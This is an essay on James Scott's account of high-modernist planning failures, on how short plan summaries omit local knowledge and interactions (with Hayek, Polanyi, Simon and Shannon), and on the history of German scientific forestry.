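# High-modernist planning failures and what legible plan descriptions leave out

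## Legible plans, local knowledge and the question of what approvers see

A cadastral map shows only the boundaries of land parcels, and governments commission such maps mainly to tax the owners. It leaves out what soil a field has, which crops grow there, how hard the ground is to work and how far away the nearest market is. A buyer would ask about all of these before asking for the exact acreage. A tax assessor would want these facts too, but they take judgement to establish, invite fraud and go out of date, whereas any trained surveyor can measure a boundary the same way anywhere in the country.

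In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott studied ambitious government schemes that were meant to improve people's lives but failed, in the worst cases with famine. His examples included scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony, the modernist capital Brasília, Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He found that the planners worked from a simplified picture of a forest, a city or a farm, and lost something they needed because the picture left it out.

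People who approve large plans depend on such pictures even more than the people who design them. As early as 1607, the English surveyor John Norden sold maps to landowners on the promise that a lord could inspect his manor from his chair. An architect's patron sees a scale model from above, a view almost no resident will ever have, and Scott believes that patrons and planners therefore often judge such plans by their sculptural qualities and visual order. This raises a narrower question than Scott's, which is whether shortening a plan for someone else's approval regularly removes the knowledge whose absence led to such failures.

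### How simplification leads to disaster

Legibility is the degree to which someone at a distance can read, count and compare a society, a landscape or a plan. The distance is essential to the idea. An official in the capital needs a cadastral map to find out who holds the meadow by the river and what its fodder is worth, but the villagers already know.

Scott begins by observing that states simplify in order to govern. Officials record only the facts that interest them, nearly always in writing, and in a static, standardized form that can be added up. To produce such facts, they define a unit or category, count and sort every case under it, and then aggregate the results. A person whose work changes from day to day is recorded as "gainfully employed" or not, and these records are combined into an employment rate. The officials who compile the rate usually know how much variety it hides,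 but they have little choice. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) makes the same point, arguing that a state that simply asked each person what they wanted would get answers too varied to use. Scott doesn't consider omission a fault in itself. A city map that included every pothole would be useless, and he thinks missing detail is a fault only if the map needs it for its purpose.

Records become harmful when officials have the power to make the world match them. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size from the street. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible, and according to Scott the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

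Land reform in Russia before the revolution went further because change was its purpose. In the village of Novoselok, each household farmed scattered narrow strips, sometimes as many as ten to fifteen, so that everyone had a share of each kind of soil and microclimate and no family lost everything in a bad year. The arrangement looked chaotic to a surveyor, but the villagers found it simple to run and readjusted the strips by moving small stakes along one side of a field. Reformers replaced the strips with seventeen separate farmsteads, each with one identifiable owner whom the state could tax. Elsewhere, peasants often registered a consolidation on paper and went on farming their strips, and during the First World War the government still did not know how much grain it could reasonably requisition from whom. The reform thus changed landholding only in part, and where it failed, it left officials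 with records that were inaccurate as well as incomplete.

Most simplification ends in nothing worse than this, and much of it does good. For what he calls a full-fledged disaster Scott requires four conditions together:

- administrative simplification of nature and society, which gives a state the capacity to intervene on a large scale;
- high modernism, his name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society and nature comprehensively on scientific principles, which supplies the desire;
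- an authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power to carry the design out;
- a civil society too weak to resist, typically after war, revolution or economic collapse, or under late colonial rule.

In a later chapter he counts three, because he treats the administrative ordering as part of high modernism. High modernism, as he describes it, drew on the prestige of science but lacked its scepticism, and its supporters came from more than one party. His list of its leading figures includes Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara and the Shah of Iran.

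Two of Scott's four conditions concern power rather than what planners knew. If Scott is right that all four are necessary, a poor description of a plan cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. If the same description went before a parliament with an active opposition, the result may be an amended project or a mediocre one. Scott himself says that high-modernist ideas could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

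Representative institutions, however, inform rulers as well as restrain them. Scott borrows here from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a free press and elections prevent famines because the press makes hunger public and elections give officials a reason to act. Dictatorships lack both, so missing knowledge and unchecked power tend to occur together in the historical record, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage each did.

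### Why following the plan is not enough

The four conditions explain how a scheme gets imposed. To explain why it then fails, Scott turns to the work-to-rule strike. Employees stay at their posts, perform exactly the duties in their job descriptions and follow every regulation to the letter, and production slows sharply. In a long action at Caterpillar, the American heavy-equipment maker, workers dropped the quicker methods they had worked out on the job and went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality.

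Following the engineers' formal procedures faithfully did not produce well-built machines, because production had been depending on habits and improvisations that appeared in no manual. Scott calls formal order "parasitic" on informal processes that it does not recognize and cannot create or maintain by itself. He extends the point to cities, villages and collective farms. Their planners also wrote rules too incomplete to run what they described, and they often suppressed the informal practices that might have made up for the omissions.

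A strike is imperfect evidence, since strikers have every reason to choose the most harmful reading of the rules. But Scott also cites a study by Ken Kusterer of machine operators who had no such motive. Their employers classed the work as unskilled, but each operator had to learn the quirks of one ageing machine, much as a driver learns that an old car pulls to the right under braking. A newcomer could not have learned these from written instructions. How far this applies to a whole society is less certain. The strike shows that formal rules are incomplete, but not that the missing part is always large or that planners could not have learned it.

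Scott calls the missing part métis, a word the Greeks used for the cunning of Odysseus. He uses it for practical knowledge that comes only from experience of a particular place or craft. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A ship's captain knows navigation in general, but when approaching a major port he hands control to a local pilot rather than rely on a longer briefing. The pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic, and much of this knowledge would be irrelevant in the next port.

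Métis overlaps with tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Anyone writing a summary should distinguish the two, because people can explain some of their métis. In the Malaysian village where Scott did fieldwork, an elderly neighbour named Mat Isa saved a mango tree from red ants. He laid out dried palm fronds in which black ants, the red ants' enemies, would lay their eggs, and then moved the fronds to the tree. When Scott asked what he was doing, Mat Isa explained it clearly. Scott complains that most of the agricultural officials would never have thought to ask.

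Scott recounts a story, which he says is a staple of medical training, about a physician who diagnosed early syphilis with remarkable accuracy but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks until all three realized that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. Before then, his knowledge was tacit and he could not have put it in a report, but afterwards any textbook could include it. Although the story is a secondhand anecdote, it shows that tacit knowledge can be put into words, in this case after weeks of patient observation.

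Some practical knowledge may be lost when it is written down. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper about which tasks suit AI systems, distinguishes operational métis from constitutive métis. Operational métis includes what engineers learn about a particular software system from being on call when it breaks, which written instructions capture only in part. Standard equipment reduces the need for it, as dredging a channel reduces the need for pilots. Constitutive métis is knowledge that formalizing destroys. An example might be the give and take between neighbours, which changes once somebody writes down who owes what. How much of the knowledge in Scott's cases was constitutive is an open question, but even an excellent plan description could not hold that part.

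### What Scott does not claim

Scott says his target is planning that shuts out local knowledge altogether, though readers sometimes take the book for an attack on planning itself or on the state. He writes that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning or even against high-modernist ideology. He credits state simplifications with much that few people would give up, including public health programmes, social security and equality before the law. He also credits the first land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China with freeing millions from something close to serfdom. He denies that his argument is anarchist, and says that outside the authoritarian case, people are left to weigh the benefits of particular state interventions against their drawbacks.

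Scott also anticipates the charge that he romanticizes tradition. He concedes that local knowledge is often bound up with domination, monopoly and exclusion, as when guilds hoard it or men keep it from women. Much of it deserves to disappear, such as the skill of scrubbing clothes on a stone, which nobody with a washing machine misses. In his best medical example, science also improved on local practice. Long before vaccination, healers on several continents learned purely by trial and error to protect people from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with weakened matter from earlier cases. This killed between 1 and 3 per cent of those treated, while vaccination, by Scott's figures, killed one in a thousand. He insists only that formal schemes cannot work without some of the practical knowledge their designers tend to dismiss. This modest claim is hard to refute. His stronger claim about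 the four conditions rests on cases that had already gone wrong, which leaves him open to the charge that he selected failures.

### Unknown, omitted, overruled

Scott asks why the plans failed. Someone designing an approval process has to ask what the plan description left out and whether including it would have changed the decision. A plan can fail because of something nobody could have written down, which is not a fault in the description. A description can also leave out a great deal without affecting the decision, because the approver would have approved the plan anyway.

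Knowledge can fail to shape a decision in three ways, which one hypothetical case can illustrate. A ministry wants to replace an upland valley's mixed crops with a single high-yielding variety of wheat.

In the unknown case, the planners don't know that frost settles in the valley's hollows in late spring and would kill the new wheat while it flowers. The herders know this, but the planners never visit in spring and never ask them, so the frost is in none of the planners' papers.

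The ministry's own agronomist has recorded the frost in an annex to a long survey, but the minister receives two pages that give the average expected yield for the valley and omit the hollows.

The first paragraph of the two pages mentions the frost. The minister reads it but overrules the warning and approves the scheme, because he has promised the president a harvest figure.

A better summary can cure only omission. It cannot supply what the planners never found out, although an honest one can state that nobody checked for frost, which is a fact the planners do have. The remedies for ignorance lie elsewhere, in field trials, in asking the herders and in giving somebody like the harbour pilot a share of control. Scott's own advice to planners belongs here: take small steps, prefer interventions that can be undone, allow for surprises and assume that the people who come later will improve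 the design. Each rule takes for granted that important facts will still be missing when the plan goes ahead. As for the minister with his harvest figure, better information is useless against him. What would help is somebody with the standing to refuse, which takes the argument back to Scott's third and fourth conditions. (Overruling need not be wicked or even mistaken. An approver may see a risk, weigh it and reasonably accept it.)

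Omission is harder to tell from ignorance in real cases than in invented ones. In his 1999 review *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Bradford DeLong retells Scott's account of the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg. The official Victor Legrand drew the line straight east across the plateau of Brie, far from the populated valley of the Marne, and the railway proved ruinously expensive. It was no secret that people lived along the Marne, but the anecdote doesn't make clear whether this was left out of the papers or whether Legrand's superiors saw it and preferred a straight line. The mushrooms, rabbits and bedding straw that villagers took from a wheat field raise a different difficulty. Scott says that cadastral officials ignored this knowledge more than they lacked it, to keep a simple formula simple. That is omission, but it began with the design of the form, well before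 anyone wrote a summary. Over time this omission becomes ignorance, because people stop collecting facts that the form has no space for.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, find both omission and something close to overruling in present-day government. They read twenty-two public documents on three American programmes: a tool for scoring the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and an ordinance on police surveillance technology in Oakland. They argue that agencies record public input in forms they can count, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and that demands not to deploy a system at all tend to drop out because they fit none of these forms. Detroit's agencies, by contrast, documented a full formal process of participation that changed nothing, so a more detailed record would not have helped the people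 who objected. The study is limited as evidence on approval. Pandey and Saxena chose the three programmes for their differences, so their study cannot be used to estimate how common each pattern is, and official documents show more about what an agency wrote down than about what its leaders would have done with a fuller account.

Most of the historical evidence has the same gap. To show that a summary was at fault, a historian would need proof that someone on the planners' side knew the decisive fact and that it was missing from what the approver read. The historian would also need some reason to think the approver would have refused or changed the plan if they had read it. Archives often contain the proof, but what the approver would have done is a matter of judgement, and the best guide is usually how the same approver reacted when bad news did arrive.

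## Why a short description can lose a plan's interactions

Two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous when taken together. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on two or more parts of a system and does not appear in descriptions of the individual parts. An official who lists each part of a plan and its merits can therefore describe every part accurately and still mislead the person who has to approve the plan.

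It is harder to say whether this happens predictably. Between 1945 and 1966, an economist, a philosopher, a student of organizations and an engineer made arguments that help answer this, though none of them was writing about plan summaries. Finding out how much real summaries lose requires experiments rather than theory.

### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which has little to do with science. His examples include a shipper who makes a living from unused space on tramp steamers and someone who knows of an idle machine. Most of this knowledge is easy to state. The shipper could write to the ministry that a certain ship has room on Thursday, but the ministry would need millions of such letters, and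 the ship would sail before anyone acted on his.

Officials deal with this volume of information by compiling statistics. Hayek thought this method removes differences in location or quality that a particular decision may depend on. A national count of tractors, for instance, doesn't separate working tractors from those waiting for a spare part.

Totals also change less than the things they count. Hayek argued that an economy has too few elements for random changes simply to cancel out. Output stays steady because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. A planner who sees only the steady total may conclude that people rarely need to adjust and draw up a plan that leaves nobody free to do so.

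Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote instead about tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already explained how this happens in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. Polanyi argued that anyone who managed to concentrate entirely on the movements would be unable to perform the skill. The cyclist knows the movements only through what they accomplish together, so his knowledge is largely knowledge of an interaction.

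The same problem arises when people try to recognize a face. The British police of the time assembled likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, he hesitated. He recognized Gold only when they showed him a film of the man walking.

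Observers can recover part of such knowledge, as the physician's colleagues did when they noticed the tremor. Motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, and some people now expect AI systems to recover more. Detecting a movement sometimes takes special equipment. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and the researchers had to amplify the muscle's electrical signal a million times to record it. But a list of movements leaves out how to coordinate them, which a learner must still discover after mastering each one.

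Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge ultimately has this structure. Preston (2022) objects that he stretched too far the results of Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes. The objection doesn't affect the example of the cyclist, which is enough for the argument here. Most of what Hayek and Polanyi describe belongs to the unknown case, which a better summary cannot fix. Hayek's remedy was to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

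### Weak links and the outline

Planners usually present what they do know in separate chapters, one for each part of the plan. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon explained why such descriptions so often work and what they lose. He asks the reader to imagine a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

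Simon enters the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles in a table. The entry is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they are separated only by a partition, and small if they are separated by a wall between rooms. He calls a system nearly decomposable when all the large entries fall into blocks, one for each room, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number chosen in advance. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to follow all later temperature changes.

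The leaks between rooms therefore hardly affect temperatures measured on the first afternoon, but they eventually bring every room to the same temperature. Someone who inspected the building only once, early on, could reasonably report that the rooms were independent. The word "aggregate" means, though, that a summary can leave out the flow from each cubicle to every distant cubicle, as long as it includes the total leak between rooms.

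An ordinary outline has a place for relations among the main parts and for relations inside each part. Simon points out that it has none for a relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another, so this information is likely to be lost. In a plan for a new settlement, the fact that a drainage canal will flood the road to the school fits neither the chapter on water nor the chapter on education.

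Simon thought this loss was usually small. His "empty world hypothesis" was that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can ignore nearly all possible interactions. He conceded that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature, and far more common than systems whose parts are all about equally linked.

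His main reason was evolutionary, which he illustrated with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other assembles each watch as a single unit and has to start over whenever the telephone rings. If each has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. In the same way, the systems that have had time to evolve are those built from stable units.

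A plan drawn up in an office has not been through such a process. Its designers may have built it in separable units, as engineers often do, but Simon's argument gives an approver no reason to assume they did. Simon also warned that complex systems without this structure may largely escape human observation and understanding. That would weaken his evidence, because the systems people have managed to describe would be a biased sample.

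### What the best short code omits

A writer with a strict limit on length has to choose what to keep. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, developed the mathematics of that choice. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he started from the idea that how much a sender must transmit depends partly on what the receiver needs, and he listed "the nature of the final destination of the information" among the factors that could reduce the amount sent.

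Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, made the idea exact. Someone first draws up a table of penalties, in which d(i, j) is the cost when the original was i and the receiver reads j. Multiplying each penalty by the probability of that pairing and adding the results gives the average distortion. The rate-distortion function R(D) is then the smallest amount of information, in bits per message, that can keep the average distortion at or below a chosen level D. In today's notation:

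R(D) = minimum of I(X; Y), over all methods for which the average of d(X, Y) is at most D

Here X is the original and Y is what the receiver reconstructs. I(X; Y) is their mutual information, which TU Berlin's *The Rate-Distortion Function* explains as the number of bits the sender has to communicate for the reconstruction. The formula gives the smallest mutual information possible among all ways of shortening the message that keep the penalty within the limit.

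Under this definition, a fact gets no space if being wrong about it carries no penalty. Suppose an office reports on a long series of projects and knows two unrelated facts about each, both as likely to be true as false: whether the project will finish on time and whether it will dry out the neighbours' wells. A perfect report takes two bits per project if the approver minds being wrong about either fact, but one bit if the approver minds only about the date. In the second case, the best code omits the wells, because including them would convey more information without reducing the penalty. If the facts are related, so that late projects are usually the ones that dry out wells, the approver can still learn something about the wells from a report on the date.

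Shannon's theory can't give the right length for a real summary, because it deals with long sequences of messages whose probabilities are known, while a minister reads one plan. But it does suggest examining the measure used to decide what to keep when a competent summary misleads. An excellent official working to a measure that counts only the completion date will reliably leave out the neighbours' wells, which a careless one might include by accident.

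### A plan with 20 parts

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A ministry plans to sink 20 wells in one valley, all drawing on the same groundwater. Each well is worth +1 on its own. Each pair of wells subtracts 0.15 from the plan's value, because pumping either one slightly lowers the water in the other. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, so the interactions subtract 190 × 0.15 = 28.5. The plan is therefore worth 20 − 28.5 = −8.5, which is worse than sinking no wells.

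The official has to describe the plan in 25 lines, so he follows a rule that seems fair: he ranks every effect by size and keeps the largest. The 20 wells fill the first 20 lines, which leaves room for five of the 190 interactions. A minister who adds up the lines gets 20 − 0.75 = +19.25. Every line is accurate, and none of the omitted effects is larger than any the official included.

Adding one line with the total of all the interactions, −28.5, would have corrected this, since the minister could use it instead of the five separate ones and get exactly −8.5. The official could have deleted one of the five to stay within 25 lines. The loss therefore came from the rule for selecting lines, not from length alone. A longer summary would have helped little under the old rule, because the visible sum turns negative only when the summary includes 134 interactions, or 154 of the 210 possible lines.

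Pairs multiply faster than parts do, so the result also depends on the size of the plan:

| Wells | Pairs | Value of wells alone | Interactions | Whole plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | +5 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| 7 | 21 | +7 | −3.15 | +3.85 |
| 10 | 45 | +10 | −6.75 | +3.25 |
| 15 | 105 | +15 | −15.75 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 190 | +20 | −28.5 | −8.5 |

A pilot scheme with ten wells would gain 3.25. Officials could truthfully report a success, and anyone who doubled that figure to estimate the full scheme's gain would expect 6.5.

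The arithmetic works only if the planner knows all 190 interactions. If nobody has measured them, no official can write the line giving their total as −28.5. The official could instead write that the wells will share water, that nobody knows how large the resulting losses will be, and that the plan makes a net loss if the average loss per pair is more than about 0.105 (20 divided by 190). A minister who read this could ask for a test on a few pairs before approving all 20 wells.

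The interactions also all have the same sign, and small effects can overturn a summary of large ones only if most of them share a sign. Suppose instead that each pair was equally likely to gain or lose 0.15, independently of the others. The total would then typically fall within about 2 of zero (0.15 times the square root of 190), the plan would be worth roughly 20, and the official's +19.25 would be a very good estimate.

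Finally, the costs here simply add up, and real ones may not. The groundwater might stay fresh with 12 wells and turn salty with a thirteenth, so there would be no fixed cost per pair to total. Simon illustrates this difficulty with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. If a faulty lock clicks whenever one dial is right, a thief can set each dial separately and needs about 500 tries. Without the clicks, he can only test whole combinations and should expect to need fifty billion billion tries. An approver who judges a plan line by line is relying on something like the clicks. Where they are absent, somebody has to test or model the plan as a whole, though the result may still fit on one line.

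### When omission is predictable

Omissions from a plan's summary are systematic if someone who knows how officials prepare their summaries, but has never seen the plan, could predict them. It is reasonable to claim this about some kinds of effects.

Short descriptions most clearly lose many small effects, because any rule that ranks items by individual size will drop them together, whatever their total. They can also lose slow effects. If the 20 wells produce their full benefit from the first year while the interference builds up evenly over ten years, the interactions reduce the benefit by only 5.7 after two years, and the plan appears to be worth +14.3. Its net value falls below zero just after year seven. Officials who have to justify the scheme with results from a two-year trial will leave the interference out or call it minor, which is consistent with the trial data.

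A short description leaves out effects outside the approver's stated goal for Shannon's reason. If the ministry asks only about the harvest in the valley, there is no penalty for omitting springs that dry up in the next valley. It is easier to predict that the description will omit something than whether the approver will end up too favourable to the plan. The wells might also give villagers clean drinking water, which a harvest figure omits too. Theory alone gives no reason to think that most unlisted effects are harmful. The reason to expect it is that a plan's promoters have a motive to find and record its side benefits, while perhaps nobody in the office has a similar motive to look for the dry springs.

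A short description can still be sufficient for a decision, even if it omits almost all the facts, as long as the approver would choose the same way after reading everything. Hayek's account of prices is the best-known example. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. A manufacturer who uses tin doesn't need to know which. He uses less because the price has risen, and so do tens of thousands of other people who have never heard of the cause.

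Hayek wrote that a decision-maker can rely on prices alone "in any small change", a condition that large plans don't meet. A firm that buys a little less tin barely changes the rest of the economy, so the current price remains a good guide. But a ministry that replants a whole region changes the supply of grain, labour and water, which changes the prices it used in its calculations.

How much the approver needs to know also depends on the choices available. The single figure −8.5 is enough for a minister who can only accept or reject the 20 wells. But if the minister could also reduce the number, the figure is a poor guide, because it doesn't show that seven wells would have been worth +3.85.

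### Whether Scott owed this to Hayek, and whether markets do better

Much of Scott's argument in *Seeing Like a State* will be familiar to readers of Hayek. DeLong's main complaint, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, is that the book's central themes are those of the Austrian economists, who had been attacking central planning since Ludwig von Mises's 1920 article, and that Scott largely overlooks this. He reports that the book's index has six references to Hayek and none to Mises. DeLong, who is not a follower of the Austrian school and describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, suspects that Scott kept his distance from the Austrians for fear of seeming to argue for free markets.

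The charge is largely fair, but it wrongly treats the two arguments as identical. One of those six references credits Hayek with the point that no command economy can replace the constant mutual adjustments of a market. Hayek's shipper also holds facts that he could state in a sentence, whereas much of what Scott's harbour pilot knows is hard to put into words, like the skill of riding a bicycle in Polanyi's example. And Scott's account of disaster depends on coercive power, which Hayek's article barely discusses.

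In his introduction, Scott had in effect already answered DeLong. He wrote that the book makes no case for unfettered markets, because its conclusions apply to market-driven standardization as much as to bureaucratic standardization. DeLong calls this claim "at best undemonstrated". He sees practical knowledge everywhere in large companies, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan and the judgement that airline pilots acquire in simulators. He argues that firms that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail and lose their customers to rivals that value skill. People buy the tasteless tomatoes that growers developed for machine picking, he says, because they are cheap.

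DeLong has the stronger argument on tomatoes. Buyers can taste what the price leaves out, and they can stop buying. A firm that loses its workers' knowledge soon sees the loss in its accounts, while a ministry with no competitors may not. But another of Scott's examples, the vulnerability of American single-crop farms to pests and epidemics, is harder to dismiss, because prices reflect only the costs that somebody in the transaction pays. A farmer who plants the same variety as all his neighbours may save money every year while slightly increasing the risk that one disease will ruin the whole district. No buyer or seller pays for that added risk, so it has no price. It has the same structure as the interference between the wells.

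## Scientific forestry in Germany

A forest of one tree species carries the same shared risk as a district where every farmer sows the same variety. Much of Germany's forest moved toward single-species planting during the nineteenth century, after officials in Prussia and Saxony had worked out how to estimate timber from a desk. Scott models the rest of *Seeing Like a State* on this story. In his account, officials recorded only the forest's timber in a table, and foresters replanted the forest to fit the table. The losses became obvious only with the second crop of trees.

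Officials worried about the wood supply because households, ironworks and shipyards all depended on it, and the Seven Years' War (1756–63) had left many German forests in a bad state. Surveyors in the Palatinate reported stretches with so few trees that birds could barely fly from one to the next. Few foresters were qualified to repair the damage, and in Prussia forestry posts often went to retired soldiers. Scott's account of this relies mostly on a chapter by the historian Henry Lowood in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), edited by Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider.

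### From counting trees to calculating them

Careful foresters already divided a wood into one section for each year its trees took to grow, and felled one section a year. This worked reasonably well for underwood, which regrows quickly, but badly for tall timber, because after a century two sections of equal area could hold very different amounts of wood. Finance officials also needed to know how much wood they could sell, and this method measured only acreage.

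Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a Saxon forest inspector who had learned his trade by experience, began to campaign for measuring how much wood a forest held. He gave his assistants birch nails in several colours, one for each size of tree, and sent them through the forest side by side, a few yards apart. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. In the evening they counted the nails left over. If a man set out with 500 red nails and came back with 380, he had marked 120 trees of that size. Foresters knew roughly how much wood a tree of each size would give, so they multiplied that amount by the number of trees of each size and added the results to estimate the total.

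In Scott's account, the men made this count on a sample plot and used five size classes. Lowood mentions neither detail and says the men went through the forest itself and marked every tree. The difference is small, but it matters because foresters only began to describe trees that nobody had looked at when they adopted later methods.

The next generation used geometry. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor from Saxe-Gotha, treated a tree as a cone, whose volume is one third of the area of its base times its height. Foresters had commonly valued a tree in proportion to its diameter, but by Oettelt's formula a tree twice as thick as another of the same height holds four times as much wood. To correct for the air in stacked firewood, he had a stack chopped into small pieces, measured them, and found that 14 to 18 of every 110 cubic feet were empty.

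Forestry writers used such measurements to define the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, and to compile what they called experience tables. A forester who knew the height and circumference of a sixty-year-old pine on good soil could look up how much wood it contained. The tables generally ignored regional differences. Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school and published his lectures on the subject in 1804, taught a procedure that went from single trees to stands to the whole forest and ended with a monetary value. He distrusted calculations that treated a tree as a cone, since real trees have branches and bends, so he trained assistants to see at a glance which table entry a tree matched. The chief forester could work at his desk from the figures they brought him.

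Johann Hossfeld, who taught mathematics to foresters, argued that counting every tree might take one observer several years, while a mathematician could produce a useful formula from a dozen or so careful observations. The new foresters assumed that differences between individual trees would cancel out in the total. This assumption is sound for estimating the timber in a forest today, provided the sample is fair, because large trees make up for stunted ones. It doesn't hold for losses from storms or insect plagues, which damage thousands of trees in the same week.

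### Replanting to fit the tables

The tables related a tree's volume of wood to its age, size and soil. They left out undergrowth, dead wood, leaf litter, the fungi that live on roots and the animals that break litter down into soil. They also left out villagers' uses of the forest, which included grazing animals and gathering fodder, thatch, acorns, kindling and medicinal bark.

Foresters did consider accidents. Hossfeld counted fires and pests among the disturbances that a forester had to measure and correct, and Cotta asked how anyone could presume to predict yields that were "dependent on a thousand accidental events". But the procedures that Lowood describes treat these events as external to the plan. The calculations do not account for the greater risk of an insect outbreak when a forester plants the insects' preferred tree on every hillside.

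The tables' omissions did little harm while the tables only described forests. During the nineteenth century, however, foresters began to grow forests whose trees closely resembled the standard tree. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. In one of Cotta's examples, his plan turned an irregular patchwork into a grid of age classes over several decades. Foresters could use this layout to arrange the felling so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind, so the plan accounted for at least one interaction between parts of the forest.

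Uniform stands were also cheaper to manage. Crews with little training could plant and fell trees by a few standard rules, and merchants received logs of even size. Foresters had first planted Norway spruce to revive exhausted mixed woods, but the first crop earned so much that few tried to bring the mixture back. According to Scott, the new forests reversed the decline in Germany's wood supply and raised the return on forest land. An eighty-year planting cycle was longer than a forester's working life, so whole careers passed in which the method worked.

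The mix of species changed greatly. According to Scott, broadleaved trees made up about three quarters of the old forest. In *Germany*, Bergen, Behrndt and Pfister report that oak, beech and other broadleaves covered 31 per cent of West Germany's forest area in the mid-1980s, while spruce, fir and Douglas fir covered 42 per cent. *The Management of Oak in Germany*, by Joyce and Gardiner, also describes a native forest very different from the modern one, with oak predominant in the northern half of the country. These shares can't show how much of the forest consisted of pure stands, since conifers may grow among beeches.

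The manuals also do not establish how forests were managed in practice. Warde (2018), in *Cameralist Writing in the Mirror of Practice*, notes that historians have moved from studying the ideas of cameralist state officials to asking how far they shaped what people did. Scott himself says that villagers kept grazing animals and gathering firewood, and that no real forest ever matched the scheme.

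### Why a second crop could grow worse

Scott quotes at length an explanation of the decline by Richard Plochmann, a forester at the University of Munich. When foresters planted spruce where broadleaved trees had stood, the young roots followed the deep channels that the old roots had left. The spruce fed on the mild humus from decades of fallen leaves, so the first crop grew very well.

The second crop had neither advantage. The soil had become more compact, so the roots stayed shallow and reached fewer nutrients. Spruce needles rot much more slowly than broad leaves, and they formed a raw, acid layer on the ground instead of mild humus. Rain carried the acids down, and they leached the soil and harmed the organisms that decompose litter. With fewer of these organisms, the needles rotted even more slowly and the raw layer built up faster. Like the heat leaking between the rooms of Simon's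 building, this interaction is slow enough for an early inspection to miss, and here the inspection would also have found unusually good growth.

A gale that fells the tall trees of one species in a mixed stand of uneven age will usually spare the smaller trees and some of the other species. It may fell every tree in a stand where all are the same height and have the same shallow roots. Specialist insects and fungi can also build up to an epidemic in a spruce plantation, because every neighboring tree is a suitable host, whereas in a mixed wood they have to get past trees they cannot use.

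German foresters noticed some of this and invented what they called forest hygiene. They put up boxes for the birds that had nested in hollow trees, and brought back ants and spiders. Schoolchildren looked after the ants' nests. The forests usually still consisted of a single species of conifer.

### Where the figure of 20 to 30 per cent comes from

Scott's only figure for the damage is a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent. He found it in Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*, which quotes Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page booklet from Oregon State University's School of Forestry. Plochmann wrote that a stand commonly dropped by one or two "site classes" over two or three generations of pure spruce, and that this drop represented a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent.

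Site classes grade growth, and Scott's bracketed explanation that they grade the quality of timber is mistaken. Foresters measure how fast a stand has grown for its age, assign it to a class and use the class to forecast how much wood it will yield. Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30 per cent therefore concerns the quantity of wood. He appears to have used a yield table to convert a fall of one or two classes into that loss of growth, which would mean that the best-known number cited against the German tables came from such a table.

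Plochmann called the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact", but in the passage Scott quotes he doesn't name any plots or districts or give the share of spruce stands affected. Scott says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale, but doesn't claim that Smith confirmed the size of the loss. The figure is best read as an experienced forester's rule of thumb for stands that declined, not as an estimate for German forestry as a whole.

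Plochmann also had no general objection to pure stands. In *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), he said that German foresters had scattered Douglas fir, an American tree, in small groups among beech, spruce and pine because they feared an unknown disease might wipe it out. The groups outgrew the surrounding trees and blew down in the first strong storm. Plochmann concluded that Douglas fir belonged in large pure stands, because it grows that way naturally after fires on the American west coast. However, he wanted Japanese larch mixed with beech to protect the soil.

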